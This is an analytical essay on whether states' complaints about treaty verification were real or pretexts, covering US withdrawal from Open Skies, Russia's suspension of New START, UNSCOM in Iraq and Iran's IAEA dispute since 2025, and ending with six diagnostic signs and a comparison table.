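The Foreign Ministry said that so many aircraft and air defence units were taking part in the exercise that controllers could not guarantee safety. It also said that Russia had offered new dates and extra time, and that the observers had declined. The explanation is plausible, since an unarmed aircraft in a live exercise is in some danger, but the treaty had a rule for such cases. If the plan for a flight crossed hazardous airspace, the host had to identify the hazard, and then coordinate with or stop the dangerous activity, or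 propose another height, route or time. Russia could argue that its offer of new dates met this rule. However, the host was supposed to raise such hazards while the two sides were agreeing the plan, and Russia already knew about its own exercise when it approved the plan for this flight.

Only part of one flight was lost, but this was probably the most serious of the three obstructions. Governments worry that a large exercise may be cover for an attack, and a flight over one is useful mainly while the troops are there. The obstruction was also part of a pattern, because the United States had complained of refusals during large exercises since 2013, according to *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (Sokov, 2021). The Foreign Ministry said that other parties often cited safety to refuse Russian flights, but it gave no example of the United States refusing a flight over an exercise.

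In early March 2020 James Gilmore, the American ambassador to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, said that Russia had promised to be less reluctant about flights over a major exercise, according to *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020), an article in the American Journal of International Law. Nobody tested the promise, because the pandemic halted all flights from the middle of that month and the United States gave notice of withdrawal before they resumed.

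### The charge that Russia was choosing targets

Pompeo's fourth ground was that Moscow "appears to use" the images to support a new doctrine of attacking critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe with precise conventional weapons. When reporters asked for details, Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, said he was "not at liberty" to give some of them. He added that the practice was "not a violation per se" but was corrosive to trust (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints*).

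Ford's concession is a little surprising, because the treaty required the parties to use the data "exclusively for the attainment of the purposes of this Treaty". Observers could photograph any point, including power stations and ports, and Canfil (2020), in *The U.S. Will Exit the Open Skies Treaty and It's Unclear Why*, found nothing in the treaty that forbade pictures of infrastructure. But using the photographs to choose targets is hard to reconcile with the treaty's purposes of openness and confidence-building, so Washington could have alleged a breach if it had good evidence. It apparently never took the complaint to the consultative commission, and Russia says the United States never complained about how Russia conducted its flights. Evidence would have been hard to produce, because the breach would consist of what an analyst in Moscow did with a lawful photograph.

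Graef finds the charge far-fetched, because the cameras had low resolution and the rules had not changed since 2002. The American escorts knew the route, had checked the cameras and were on board. Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who had run the US Navy's strategic missile programmes, told Congress in 2016 that the flights added only "incremental value" to Russia's other intelligence. But that same year the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Vincent Stewart, told Congress that Russia was getting "incredible foundational intelligence" on American bases, ports and infrastructure. The commander of US nuclear forces, Cecil Haney, gave a similar warning. Stewart and Haney both served under President Obama, so the worry did not originate with Trump's advisers.

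Critics noticed that the administration called the treaty both obsolete and dangerous. Trump's arms control envoy, Marshall Billingslea, said that anyone could now download commercial satellite pictures in seconds. If so, Russia could too, and had little need for flights with American officers on board. Both complaints could still be true, since the flights could have been worth more to Russia, which had fewer satellites, than to the United States. Supporters of the treaty also gave some evidence that the flights had intelligence value. A former senior American official told Reif and Bugos that the United States had used them to photograph Russian railway lines that were hard to capture in one satellite pass, and that this helped it understand how Russia might move nuclear warheads. Russian crews could have photographed American railways in the same way.

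The misuse charge could therefore be true, and "far-fetched" may be slightly too strong. But outsiders cannot test it, and a government that makes such a charge without evidence cannot expect others to rely on it. This kind of misuse had also been possible from the beginning. American negotiators had insisted that every party open all its territory, and in 1993 the Senate's intelligence committee considered the risk and concluded that the flights would reveal "little or no sensitive defense information". The permitted resolution had not changed since then, although digital cameras had begun to replace film.

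### The case for leaving

Tim Morrison, who had worked on Trump's National Security Council, gave the fullest public defence of the decision in *Russia Flouts Another Treaty. So We're Leaving It*. He argued that arms control is a means to security and that its supporters often treat it as an end. The treaty was meant to create openness. In his view, if one party used that openness to prepare attacks on the others, the treaty was making them less safe, whether or not that party had broken a particular article. He also thought the flights had failed at their own purpose, because they had not warned anyone of Russia's invasions of its neighbours or its intervention in Syria.

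In Morrison's account, the risks also fell unequally. The United States had critical infrastructure, such as its nuclear command system, that most European countries lacked, so the allies could value the treaty without bearing its main risk. Commercial satellites now offered them cheap pictures that they could share freely, while the flights required an expensive fleet. The Heritage Foundation's *Donald Trump Is Right to Dump the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) put the price of replacing the two ageing American aircraft at about $200 million.

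The Heritage article, by Peter Brookes, also argued that Russia would have less reason to keep any agreement if its violations had no consequences. Russia had kept observers away from the Georgian border since 2010 and restricted their flights over Kaliningrad since 2014, despite years of complaints. Pompeo said Russia behaved as if it could turn its obligations "off and on at will", and Ford said it treated them as guidelines or options. Poland, which did not want to end the flights, also declared that efforts to bring Russia back into compliance had failed.

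The enforcement argument is the most persuasive of these because it does not depend on secret evidence or on the size of any single restriction. A state that picks which inspections to allow can make a monitoring system useless when it is most needed, and the Tsentr refusal was an example. But leaving was a poor way to enforce the treaty, because the United States gave up its flights over Russia while Russia kept the right to fly over American bases in Europe. Washington had also used a milder penalty in 2017, when it limited flights over Hawaii.

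Complaints had sometimes succeeded. In 2016 Russia dropped a minimum altitude over Chechnya that had troubled observers for years, and the United States opened all its island territories to flights, as Russia had repeatedly asked. In 2017 Russia said it would stop closing airspace when important officials were travelling. The argument that satellites could replace the flights also has a weakness. Pranay Vaddi, a former State Department official, warned that in a crisis other governments would dismiss commercial pictures as doctored or biased, which they could hardly do with pictures their own officers had helped to collect.

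### What the administration did before it left

The American record on compliance changed in wording before it changed much in substance. In the public versions of its annual reports from 2005 to 2017, the State Department expressed concern about Russia's conduct but did not formally find a violation of the treaty. It first did so in the 2018 report, which was also the first written entirely under the Trump administration. Although the border strip and the Kaliningrad limit were by then eight and four years old, which might suggest that the administration was preparing to leave, the finding could have been an honest judgement after years of failed talks. Sokov reports that the Obama administration had itself been close to a formal accusation in 2016.

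The Defense Department still wanted to stay in the treaty. In 2017 General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that it would be best to keep the treaty despite the violations. In May 2018, a month after the finding, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis wrote to a senator that the treaty remained in America's best interests and that the observation aircraft needed replacing. The aircraft broke down so often that in 2017 the United States completed only 64 per cent of its planned flights over Russia. By that measure, the United States lost more observation that year to its own maintenance problems than to the Kaliningrad limit and the border strip, neither of which stopped a whole flight.

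Washington also never claimed that Russia had committed a material breach, which would have allowed it to suspend the treaty at once, as it had suspended the INF Treaty. Richter thinks Washington would have had difficulty proving that the restrictions defeated the treaty's purpose. The State Department acknowledged that the vast majority of flights took place without incident. Georgia was the only party to call Russia's conduct a material breach.

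In February 2020 Russia let an American, Estonian and Lithuanian team fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad, five more than the 500-kilometre limit. The extra distance made no military difference, but Russia had not allowed so long a flight since 2014, and Gilmore called it "very cooperative". Graef could not tell whether it was a real opening or a gesture meant to embarrass Washington. A request for a longer flight would have helped to settle this, but the pandemic intervened. In May Ford dismissed the February flight as "very slightly longer".

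Pompeo said that the United States might reconsider if Russia returned to full compliance. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Withdraw from Open Skies Treaty* reports that when a reporter asked Ford what Russia would have to do, he called this "a fact pattern we'll have to deal with when we encounter it". His answer is among the strongest signs that the administration did not expect to stay in the treaty. In the INF dispute, the administration had at least demanded a specific remedy, the destruction of the missiles. Ford, the official responsible, could easily have named remedies for Open Skies, such as an end to the 500-kilometre limit, but he did not.

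The allies had given Washington their views in talks and in answers to a written questionnaire. After the announcement, twelve European governments, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, said that they shared the concerns about Russia's conduct but would keep implementing the treaty, which they called "functioning and useful". The German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, said that Germany, France, Poland and Britain had repeatedly told Pompeo that the problems did not justify leaving. These governments were closer to Kaliningrad than the United States was and had more to lose from obstructed flights, so their judgement that the flaws were tolerable carries some weight. But they also had few satellites and so depended more on the treaty, which may have made them more forgiving.

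Other steps suggest that the decision came well before the announcement. Trump's intention to leave was public by October 2019, and the administration told NATO of it in November. Congress had set aside $41.5 million towards new observation aircraft, but Defence Secretary Mark Esper told lawmakers in March 2020 that he had stopped the spending until there was a decision about the treaty. The Air Force cancelled the aircraft programme in July, during the notice period, when Washington was still officially open to staying. Davis's *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* places the exit in a series with the American withdrawals from the Iran nuclear deal and the INF Treaty.

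The timing of the notice also mattered. Six months' notice from 22 May meant that the United States would leave on 22 November, whoever won the presidential election earlier that month. If the administration had first given Congress the 120 days' warning that the law required, starting on 22 May, it could not have notified the other parties before 19 September, and the United States would have left in March 2021, two months into the next presidential term. Reif and Bugos (2020) wrote in May, in *Future of Open Skies Remains Bleak*, that formal notice could come by the end of September. Trump had stated a constitutional objection to the law when he signed it, so the administration might have ignored the requirement in any year. Sokov doubts that Trump, who expected to win, cared about the date, but thinks that some officials and members of Congress may have wanted to make the exit irreversible.

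There was also a personal element. In 2017 a Russian flight passed over Trump's golf resort at Bedminster, New Jersey, which annoyed him, according to a New York Times report repeated by The Moscow Times (2020). Morrison wrote that when the flight photographed Bedminster and the White House, "the administration took notice". The flight was lawful, as far as anyone has shown, and pictures of a golf resort have no obvious military use.

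The administration would probably have left the treaty even without the obstruction, since it showed so little interest in ending the obstruction. That makes the obstruction a pretext, even though it was real. The misuse charge is harder to classify. The public evidence for it is much weaker, but senior officers had believed it for years, and some of the officials who pushed for withdrawal may have sincerely feared Russian cameras. President Biden, who had condemned the withdrawal as a candidate, decided in 2021 not to rejoin. His administration told allies that a return would "send the wrong message to Russia" given its violations. Another reason was that rejoining would probably have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

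### Russia follows

Russia at first seemed likely to stay in the treaty. In December 2019 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said Russia would not simply mirror an American exit, according to Riddle, a website on Russian affairs. Only about 14 per cent of Russia's flights had been over the United States, so it stood to keep most of the treaty's benefits. In June 2020, however, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said the chance to observe American territory had been the key condition for Russia's ratification.

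Russia then made its own complaint about monitoring. The United States could no longer request images of Russia, but its NATO allies could, and Moscow expected them to pass the images on. At the treaty's review conference in October, Ryabkov said that the allies would face "a conflict of obligations" (Reif and Bugos, *Russia Highlights Unresolved Open Skies Issues*, 2020). In November Lavrov asked the remaining parties to promise in writing to keep the data among themselves and not to forbid flights over parts of their territory because American bases were there.

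The fear was reasonable, and Richter thought Moscow would probably be right to suspect such sharing, though the treaty forbade it. But the harm would have been slight, because American satellites were excellent and the United States had been entitled to the pictures until that November. Richter added that Russia had probably been getting secret reports on CFE inspections from Belarus, Kazakhstan and Armenia since it suspended that treaty. Russia had a stronger point about reciprocity, since the United States might continue to see Russia through its allies' cameras while Russia could no longer fly over the United States.

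The remedy Russia asked for would not have solved the problem. The parties were already bound to keep the data among themselves, and a second promise would have been just as hard to check, because nobody can observe what allied intelligence services tell each other. Even a sincere promise might not have covered reports based on the pictures. Sokov concludes that Moscow wanted a political gesture from the Europeans, a sign that they would try to save the treaty.

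On 11 December 2020 Russia proposed new rules on data, and on 22 December it threatened to begin withdrawing unless the other parties accepted them in legally binding form by 1 January. The commission was due to discuss the matter on 25 January. Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum on 30 December but said they remained open to talks. On 15 January 2021, ten days before the meeting, Russia announced that it was starting its domestic procedures for withdrawal. It accused the United States of having used a "fictitious pretext" to leave, according to The Moscow Times' *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021), but at least the US complaint about obstructed flights was true.

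Russia acted hastily over the data, but its government then took months over the kind of paperwork it had completed in days when it extended New START. Lavrov also said Russia would stay if the United States came back. A returning United States would have regained its right to every picture of Russia, so Moscow can hardly have objected to Washington seeing them. It objected to getting nothing in return. The data complaint expressed that grievance only indirectly, and the Europeans could not have resolved it by signing anything.

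The Biden administration told Russia at the end of May 2021 that it would not rejoin the treaty, and the Russian parliament finished approving Russia's withdrawal on 2 June. Russia left on 18 December 2021, according to the depositary's list of parties, the Government of Canada's *Treaty on Open Skies, Helsinki, 24 March 1992*. During the 2014 crisis, Western states had made 22 flights over western Russia and Ukraine in five months to observe Russian forces there. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, they no longer had the right to fly over Russia.

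## The claim that inspections are unequal or a cover for spying: New START, Iraq and Iran

In 2020 the United States accused Russia of using observation flights to choose targets. Two years later Russia made a similar charge against American inspectors, who had the right to visit its nuclear bases under New START. By February 2023 Moscow was also complaining that its own inspectors could not travel to the United States, that it could not confirm the Americans had disabled some of their launchers and bombers, and that visiting Americans might help Ukraine attack Russian airfields. Iraq called the inspectors working there spies in the 1990s, with some justification, and Iran has made the same accusation since 2025.

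### What New START inspectors did

Each side could make up to 18 visits a year. Up to ten were to bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could pick a missile and count its warheads. The other eight covered sites that held only non-deployed weapons, including launchers that the host said it had converted or eliminated. The warhead counts were the hardest part to replace, because satellite images can show a silo or a parked bomber but not the number of warheads under a missile's nose cone. The two governments declared their totals twice a year, and random counts made a false declaration risky.

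By February 2023, the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections under New START and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, some about weapons moving between bases, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article in the American Journal of International Law. In March 2020 they agreed to pause inspections because of the pandemic but kept exchanging data and notifications. They began discussing a restart in mid-2021 but did not reach an agreement. The United States declined to renew the pause in June 2022, and on 8 August it notified Russia that it intended to inspect a site. Within a day, Russia had exempted all its facilities from inspection.

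Russia relied on a clause that allowed temporary exemptions from inspections. The State Department replied that the clause was for specific conditions at specific facilities, and that Russia had named none. The American reading is more convincing, because if a party could close every base at once, without a reason tied to any of them, the right to inspect would be worthless.

### Air routes and visas

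Russia said in August 2022 that American travel and visa restrictions had in effect deprived it of its right to inspect. The complaint was plausible, because Western governments had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft after Russia invaded Ukraine that February. It was also a fair kind of complaint, since a treaty with equal inspection rights is out of balance if only one side can travel.

*Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023) reports that the United States said Russian inspectors had the visas they needed, that the aircraft Russia had designated for inspections had usable routes, and that inspectors could also take commercial flights. Washington was still saying this in early 2023, and travel may have been harder the previous summer. But diplomats can solve problems with visas and flight paths, and the treaty had a body for doing so, the Bilateral Consultative Commission.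 The commission was due to meet in Cairo in late November 2022, for the first time in a year, with the inspections on its agenda.

Russia called the meeting off a few days beforehand. Its officials said the decision came from the "political level", and the Foreign Ministry blamed the "extremely negative situation in Russian-American relations". Neither explanation mentioned visas. The treaty required the session to take place within 45 days of the date first requested, and Russia refused to set a new date. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov later accused the United States of cancelling the talks, but according to members of Congress cited in CSIS's *Russia Suspends New START and Increases Nuclear Risks*, the American delegation had turned up in Cairo.

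In January 2023 the State Department found that Russia was violating New START by refusing inspections and failing to hold the meeting. Its spokesperson said Russia need only allow inspections and hold the meeting to return to compliance. Russia could have tested the American assurances by requesting to inspect an American site and publicising any problems. Its refusal even to meet suggests it was not very interested in fixing the travel problem.

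### Submarine launchers and bombers

Russia's oldest complaint came closest to a real verification problem. To meet New START's limits, the United States had converted 56 launch tubes on its Trident missile submarines and 41 B-52H bombers so that they could no longer deliver nuclear weapons. Moscow said the Americans had not done this in a way Russia could confirm.

On 1 March 2023 the United States declared exactly 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and heavy bombers, the most the treaty allowed. If the 97 converted tubes and aircraft still counted, the total was 897, about 12 per cent over the limit. Russia's complaint was therefore serious, if correct. The State Department replied that it had displayed the converted launchers and bombers and that Russia could examine them as the treaty provided. Bugos describes the dispute as years old. Outsiders cannot settle it, because it depends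 on how easily American technicians could reverse the conversions.

It is much easier to judge whether Russia suspended the treaty because of its complaint about the converted launch tubes and bombers. Russia had already made that complaint when it agreed, in early 2021, to extend New START for five years, the longest extension the treaty allowed. The tubes and bombers did not change for the worse after that. Russia also gave up its best way to check the conversions when it stopped the inspection visits.

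### Inspectors and the war in Ukraine

In December 2022 Ukrainian drones struck Engels, a Russian nuclear bomber base deep inside the country. In February 2023 the Russian Foreign Ministry called it "openly cynical" for the United States to ask to inspect such facilities while helping Ukraine attack them. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that NATO's satellites and reconnaissance aircraft were working around the clock for Ukraine. Washington answered that the war did not excuse Russia from its obligations. This legal reply did not address what an inspector at a bomber base might notice and pass on.

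The fear had some basis. An inspector walking around an airfield might see shelters, guard posts or damage that satellites miss, and few governments at war would want to show these to a country arming their enemy. But Russia's conduct fits the fear poorly. The exemption clause suited this situation, and Russia could have cited the attack to exempt Engels. Instead, it had closed all its sites to inspection four months before the attack, including missile fields in Siberia that Ukraine could not reach. Russia also kept sending the treaty's notifications until February 2023, and a message about a bomber's movements would probably have been more useful to someone planning a strike than what an inspector remembered from a visit.

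Ukraine did not need New START inspections to attack Russian bombers. In June 2025 it used drones smuggled into Russia in trucks to damage or destroy bombers at several bases, one of them in eastern Siberia. By then no American had inspected a Russian base under the treaty for more than five years.

### What Russia wanted in return

President Putin announced the suspension on 21 February 2023 and said that Russia was not withdrawing. *Russia Suspends New START* (Bugos, 2023) reports that Russia would resume participation only if the United States ended its support for Ukraine, and France and Britain brought their nuclear arsenals into arms control talks. Neither condition concerned inspections, so on Russia's own terms the suspension would have continued even if Washington had conceded every point about visas, flight routes, launch tubes and the conduct of inspectors.

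Russia made little effort to hide that its reasons for suspending New START went beyond compliance. The Foreign Ministry accused the United States of a material breach, but it also said that American efforts to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia amounted to a fundamental change of circumstances. Anatoly Antonov, who had negotiated the treaty for Russia, said that arms control "cannot be isolated from geopolitical realities". Lavrov had made a similar complaint the previous August, saying it was "not very fair" for a government that treated Russia as an enemy to care only about being allowed to inspect. Heather Williams of CSIS, an American research institute, thought that Moscow had probably tried to use the treaty as leverage to stop military aid to Ukraine. Andrey Baklitskiy, a Russian arms control analyst, called the suspension "a political decision".

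One could defend the complaint about inspectors as part of that wider grievance, since a government that thinks it is fighting the United States by proxy may really find American officers on its bases intolerable. If so, Russia objected because of the hostility between the two countries and would have objected even to perfectly run inspections. Its specific complaints about travel and launch tubes were still pretexts, though the one about tubes may have been true.

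### Countermeasures and expiry

In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads against a limit of 1,550, so a single missile carrying two extra warheads would have put it over. The State Department thought Russia had probably stayed under the limit through the end of 2022 and that its violations did not threaten American security. But it warned that without inspections it would become unable to verify the warhead limit adequately.

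The United States held that Russia's suspension was legally invalid and that Russia was still bound by the treaty. It responded in steps that it called proportionate and reversible. In March 2023 it stopped giving Russia its twice-yearly data, though it voluntarily published its totals in May. In June it stopped its daily notifications and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors, which made true a complaint about visas that Russia had first made ten months earlier. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, and Russia promised to keep announcing its missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

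New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty has replaced it. Putin had offered to keep observing its central limits while the two governments worked out a new framework. Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected the offer and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China. Concern about verification alone does not easily explain the refusal, since the alternative was no limits and no inspections either. The refusal did leave the United States free to respond to China's growing arsenal.

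The Kremlin said in September that talks on a replacement for New START should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they announced no limits, no inspections and no date for negotiations. In 2023 Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists estimated that the American and Russian strategic forces would roughly double if both countries loaded their existing missiles and bombers with as many warheads as they could carry.

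### Iraq and the UN Special Commission

Russia never showed that American inspectors had spied for Ukraine, but Iraq's charge that its inspectors were spying turned out to be partly true. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with ranges above 150 kilometres, and kept an embargo on Iraqi oil until Iraq complied. The Council set up the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy the weapons, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. Iraq had accepted these terms after losing the war, and they contained no withdrawal clause, so its only way out was to stop cooperating.

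UNSCOM had no intelligence service of its own, so it borrowed inspectors from national governments, used an American U-2 spy plane over Iraq and took tips from several countries, including Israel. It needed this help because Iraq lied persistently, denying until 1995 that it had ever had a biological weapons programme. The inspectors concluded that the security services guarding Saddam Hussein were also hiding documents and equipment, so from 1996 UNSCOM listened to their radio traffic. This was a sensible way to find hidden files, but it would also reveal information about the president.

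In January 1999 The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the United States had used this operation to collect intelligence on Saddam's security for its own purposes. Scott Ritter, a former American marine who had led many of the toughest inspections, said that Washington had taken control of the eavesdropping in 1998 and had stopped sharing most of the results with UNSCOM. In March the Post reported that American agents had also hidden equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and had used it for about three years to intercept Iraqi military communications without UNSCOM's knowledge. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, denied that the commission had spied for anyone, which may have been true as far as he knew. American officials said that the intelligence work had served the inspections, which is a fair description of the search for hidden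 files but a poor one of the equipment in the camera system.

By then Iraq had been making the accusation for years. It ordered American inspectors out in November 1997 and blocked a team led by Ritter two months later. On 5 August 1998 it stopped inspections of new sites, and on 31 October it stopped all of UNSCOM's work, including routine monitoring. It backed down in November under threat of air strikes. In mid-December Butler reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully, the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. The targets included the headquarters of the security services that UNSCOM had been studying, so many Iraqis and some Western critics concluded that the inspections had helped to choose the targets.

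Iraq was hiding less than its accusers thought. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had no significant stocks of banned weapons later in the decade. It was mostly hiding documents, know-how and evidence of earlier lies. Saddam also hoped to restart some programmes once the embargo ended, and did not want Iran to know how weak he was.

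This makes it hard to classify Iraq's claim. The spying was real, and it was more serious than anything Russia could point to in 2022. But Iraq was probably more concerned with the embargo. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright had said in 1997 that the United States did not agree that disarmament alone should end the embargo. On the day Iraq stopped all cooperation, President Clinton signed a law that made Saddam's removal an aim of American policy. An Iraqi official who knew of no remaining weapons and expected no reward for proving it had good reason to stop inspections even without the spying.

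In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose inspectors were employees of the United Nations. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments could give the commission intelligence but get none back. These changes fairly directly addressed the complaint about spying, but Iraq still refused to admit inspectors until November 2002, when it faced an American invasion. Iraq had other reasons to refuse, since the resolution promised only to suspend the embargo and Iraq had little reason to trust a second commission after what had happened with the first. Still, its refusal for nearly three years suggests that ending the spying was not its main aim.

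### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's governing board found that Iran had broken its inspection agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States later joined the bombing of Iran's uranium enrichment plants. By the end of June the Iranian parliament had voted to suspend cooperation with the agency, and President Masoud Pezeshkian brought the law into force on 2 July. The law allowed inspectors to return only with the approval of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, which had to be satisfied that nuclear sites and scientists were safe. Iran did not leave the NPT, so in the agency's view its obligations continued. The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October 2026 that granting access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

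Iranian officials accused the agency of passing confidential information to Israel, which had killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists during the attacks, and said the board's finding had given Israel an excuse to attack. Grossi replied that nobody could seriously believe that an IAEA report had caused the war, and that the report had contained little that was new. His reply answers the accusation about the excuse well, but not the one about leaks, for which Iran has produced no public evidence that outsiders could check. Israel had little need of the agency's help, since the main enrichment plants had been publicly known for years and Israeli agents had stolen a large part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran in 2018.

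But the history of UNSCOM makes the accusation harder to dismiss. Butler had also denied spying, and American agents had in fact been using his cameras. The head of an inspectorate can vouch for the rules and perhaps for the staff, but not for what every member government has done with the equipment or with the officials it lends. So a denial from Grossi, however honest, is less convincing than it would have been before 1999, which helps a government with something to hide as much as one with a real grievance. States do not need a precedent to make the charge, since North Korea called its inspectors partial six years before the disclosures about Iraq, but the precedent makes others more likely to believe it. The spying in Iraq gave the United States a few years of intelligence on one government, and every inspectorate since has faced the same suspicion.

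The United States added to the suspicion in 2026 by offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran complained to the IAEA and stressed that the agency must keep what it learned confidential, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The offer gives anyone who has been inside an Iranian plant a reason to leak information, though it is not evidence that any inspector had done so. Iran could ask for stricter rules on who handles inspection data and how.

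The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In June a 14-point memorandum between Washington and Tehran set out principles for ending the war, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Iran's deputy foreign minister said none were planned. In September the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council; Russia and China voted against. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, responded that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", and that President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

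In November Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while President Trump was threatening further attacks. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied on 19 November that Grossi had found no technical reason to keep inspectors out (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Ten days later Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections of the attacked sites until the IAEA condemned the strikes, according to Iranian state television (Press TV, *Iran's nuclear chief*, 2026).

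Some of these conditions concern inspectors' safety, and the danger to them is real after two bombing campaigns in nine months. But a condemnation from the IAEA would not protect a site or stop a leak. Iran has also let inspectors into the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, most recently from 12 to 15 September. If it thought every inspector was a spy, it would presumably have closed Bushehr too, although that plant runs on Russian fuel and has few secrets.

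The refusal does protect Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium. Before the attacks the IAEA put it at 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade and enough, according to Grossi, for as many as ten bombs. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have not seen it since June 2025. They have also never visited a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told them about just before the war. They were due there on the day the bombing started, and the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. A government that feared another air strike would want to keep the uranium's location secret, but so would one considering a bomb, so the secrecy alone does not show Iran's motive.

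Iran told the agency in November that it had a "firm commitment" to resume inspections once conditions allowed. Its members of parliament were meanwhile debating whether to leave the NPT, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Some of them had submitted a bill for withdrawal in September. If Iran gives notice, it can cite the bombing of nuclear sites that were under international inspection, which would be far stronger grounds than North Korea gave in 1993, whatever Iran's real reason for leaving.

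## How to tell a real complaint from a pretext

Six signs help observers tell whether a complaint about verification is a government's real reason for leaving a treaty. They concern how the government complains, what it asks for, and what it does when somebody offers to fix the problem. None of them settles the matter alone, and governments can easily fake some of them.

### Six signs

A government that wants a problem fixed has reason to name the site, date, rule or device involved, so that the other parties can check the complaint and know what to change. A vague complaint is safer for a government that wants an excuse, because nobody can remedy it. A sincere government that has to protect its intelligence sources can still be specific in private, as Washington says it was with Moscow about the 9M729 missile.

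Outsiders can also check whether the government used the treaty's own procedure. A government that hopes to stay will normally go to the consultative commission or call a conference before it decides to leave. Attending these meetings after the decision is weaker evidence of a real complaint. Canfil points out that a party to Open Skies could also call a conference to amend the treaty if two others supported it. Washington could have used this route to propose a rule against photographing power stations and ports, but it apparently never did.

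A remedy matches the flaw if it would remove the flaw and do little else. A government that complains about locked gates and asks the other side to open them is asking for a matching remedy. If it instead asks for an end to arms shipments to a neighbour, the gates are probably not its main concern.

The closest thing to a test is how the complaining government responds to a proposal that would fix the flaw and keep the treaty in force. A government that is leaving because of the flaw should usually accept. It also helps to know how other parties harmed by the same flaw view it. If they find it tolerable, the complainant should be able to explain why its own position is worse.

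The last sign is how the government behaves after it leaves. If it left because of poor monitoring, it should look for other ways to watch its former partners, keep the limits it did not object to, and offer to return once the monitoring is fixed. If it promptly builds what the treaty banned, it probably left partly because of the ban.

### The four exits compared

| Sign | CFE (Russia, 2007) | INF (United States, 2019) | Open Skies (United States, 2020) | New START (Russia, 2022–2023) |
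|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific complaint | Yes, six grounds, most of them easy to check | Yes to Russia, much less so to the public | Yes on obstructed flights, no on misuse of images | Yes on launch tubes, bombers and visas, no on "strategic defeat" |
| Use of the procedure | Yes, it called a conference, but it turned down another | Yes, two commission meetings and many others | Yes on obstruction, apparently not on misuse | No, it called off the commission's session and set no new date |
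| Remedy matches flaw | Mostly, but it also wanted the flank limits on Russia lifted | Yes for Russia's missile, no for China's | It named nothing beyond full compliance | No, it asked for changes over Ukraine and the French and British arsenals |
| Response to a repair offer | Rejected a package of doubtful adequacy | Refused a display that could not settle the range | Dismissed a slightly longer flight, which was hardly a repair | Did not test American assurances about travel |
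| Others harmed by the flaw | No other party suspended at the time | NATO allies agreed and blamed Russia | Allies agreed about obstruction but stayed in | No other state had inspection rights |
| Conduct after exit | Refused all inspections, but promised no massive build-up | Tested a missile of the banned class within weeks | Did not return, even under a new president | Said it kept to the numerical limits |

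If a complaint is specific and other parties share it, that is mainly evidence that a flaw exists and matters. The remedy a government asks for, its response to an offer and its later conduct are better evidence of why it left. Most of the conflicts in the table come from this difference.

NATO said that Russia would bear "sole responsibility" for the end of the INF Treaty, Courthouse News reported in February 2019. But the United States tested a missile soon after the treaty lapsed, which suggests that it also wanted to be free of the treaty's limits.

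Russia did fairly well on the first two signs over the CFE Treaty. But when NATO offered an emergency conference about the suspension in July 2007, a senior Russian defence official, Yevgeny Buzhinsky, did not see "much point" in one, according to RFE/RL's *Russia Dismisses NATO Offer For Talks On CFE Suspension* (2007). He preferred work on a new or adapted treaty, which was consistent with Russia's request in June. Still, Russia had already called one conference to get a hearing and had little to lose by attending another.

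Belarus borders Latvia and Lithuania, two of the states with no CFE limits, so it had much the same reason as Russia to worry about the gap in coverage. It had also ratified the adapted treaty, but Boese found in 2008 that it had not followed Russia's suspension. Belarus had no war in the Caucasus and no quarrel with the flank limits there, which fits the view that those limits mattered more to Moscow than its list of six complaints suggested. But Belarus also had a smaller army and less to gain from a confrontation with NATO, so the comparison is only suggestive.

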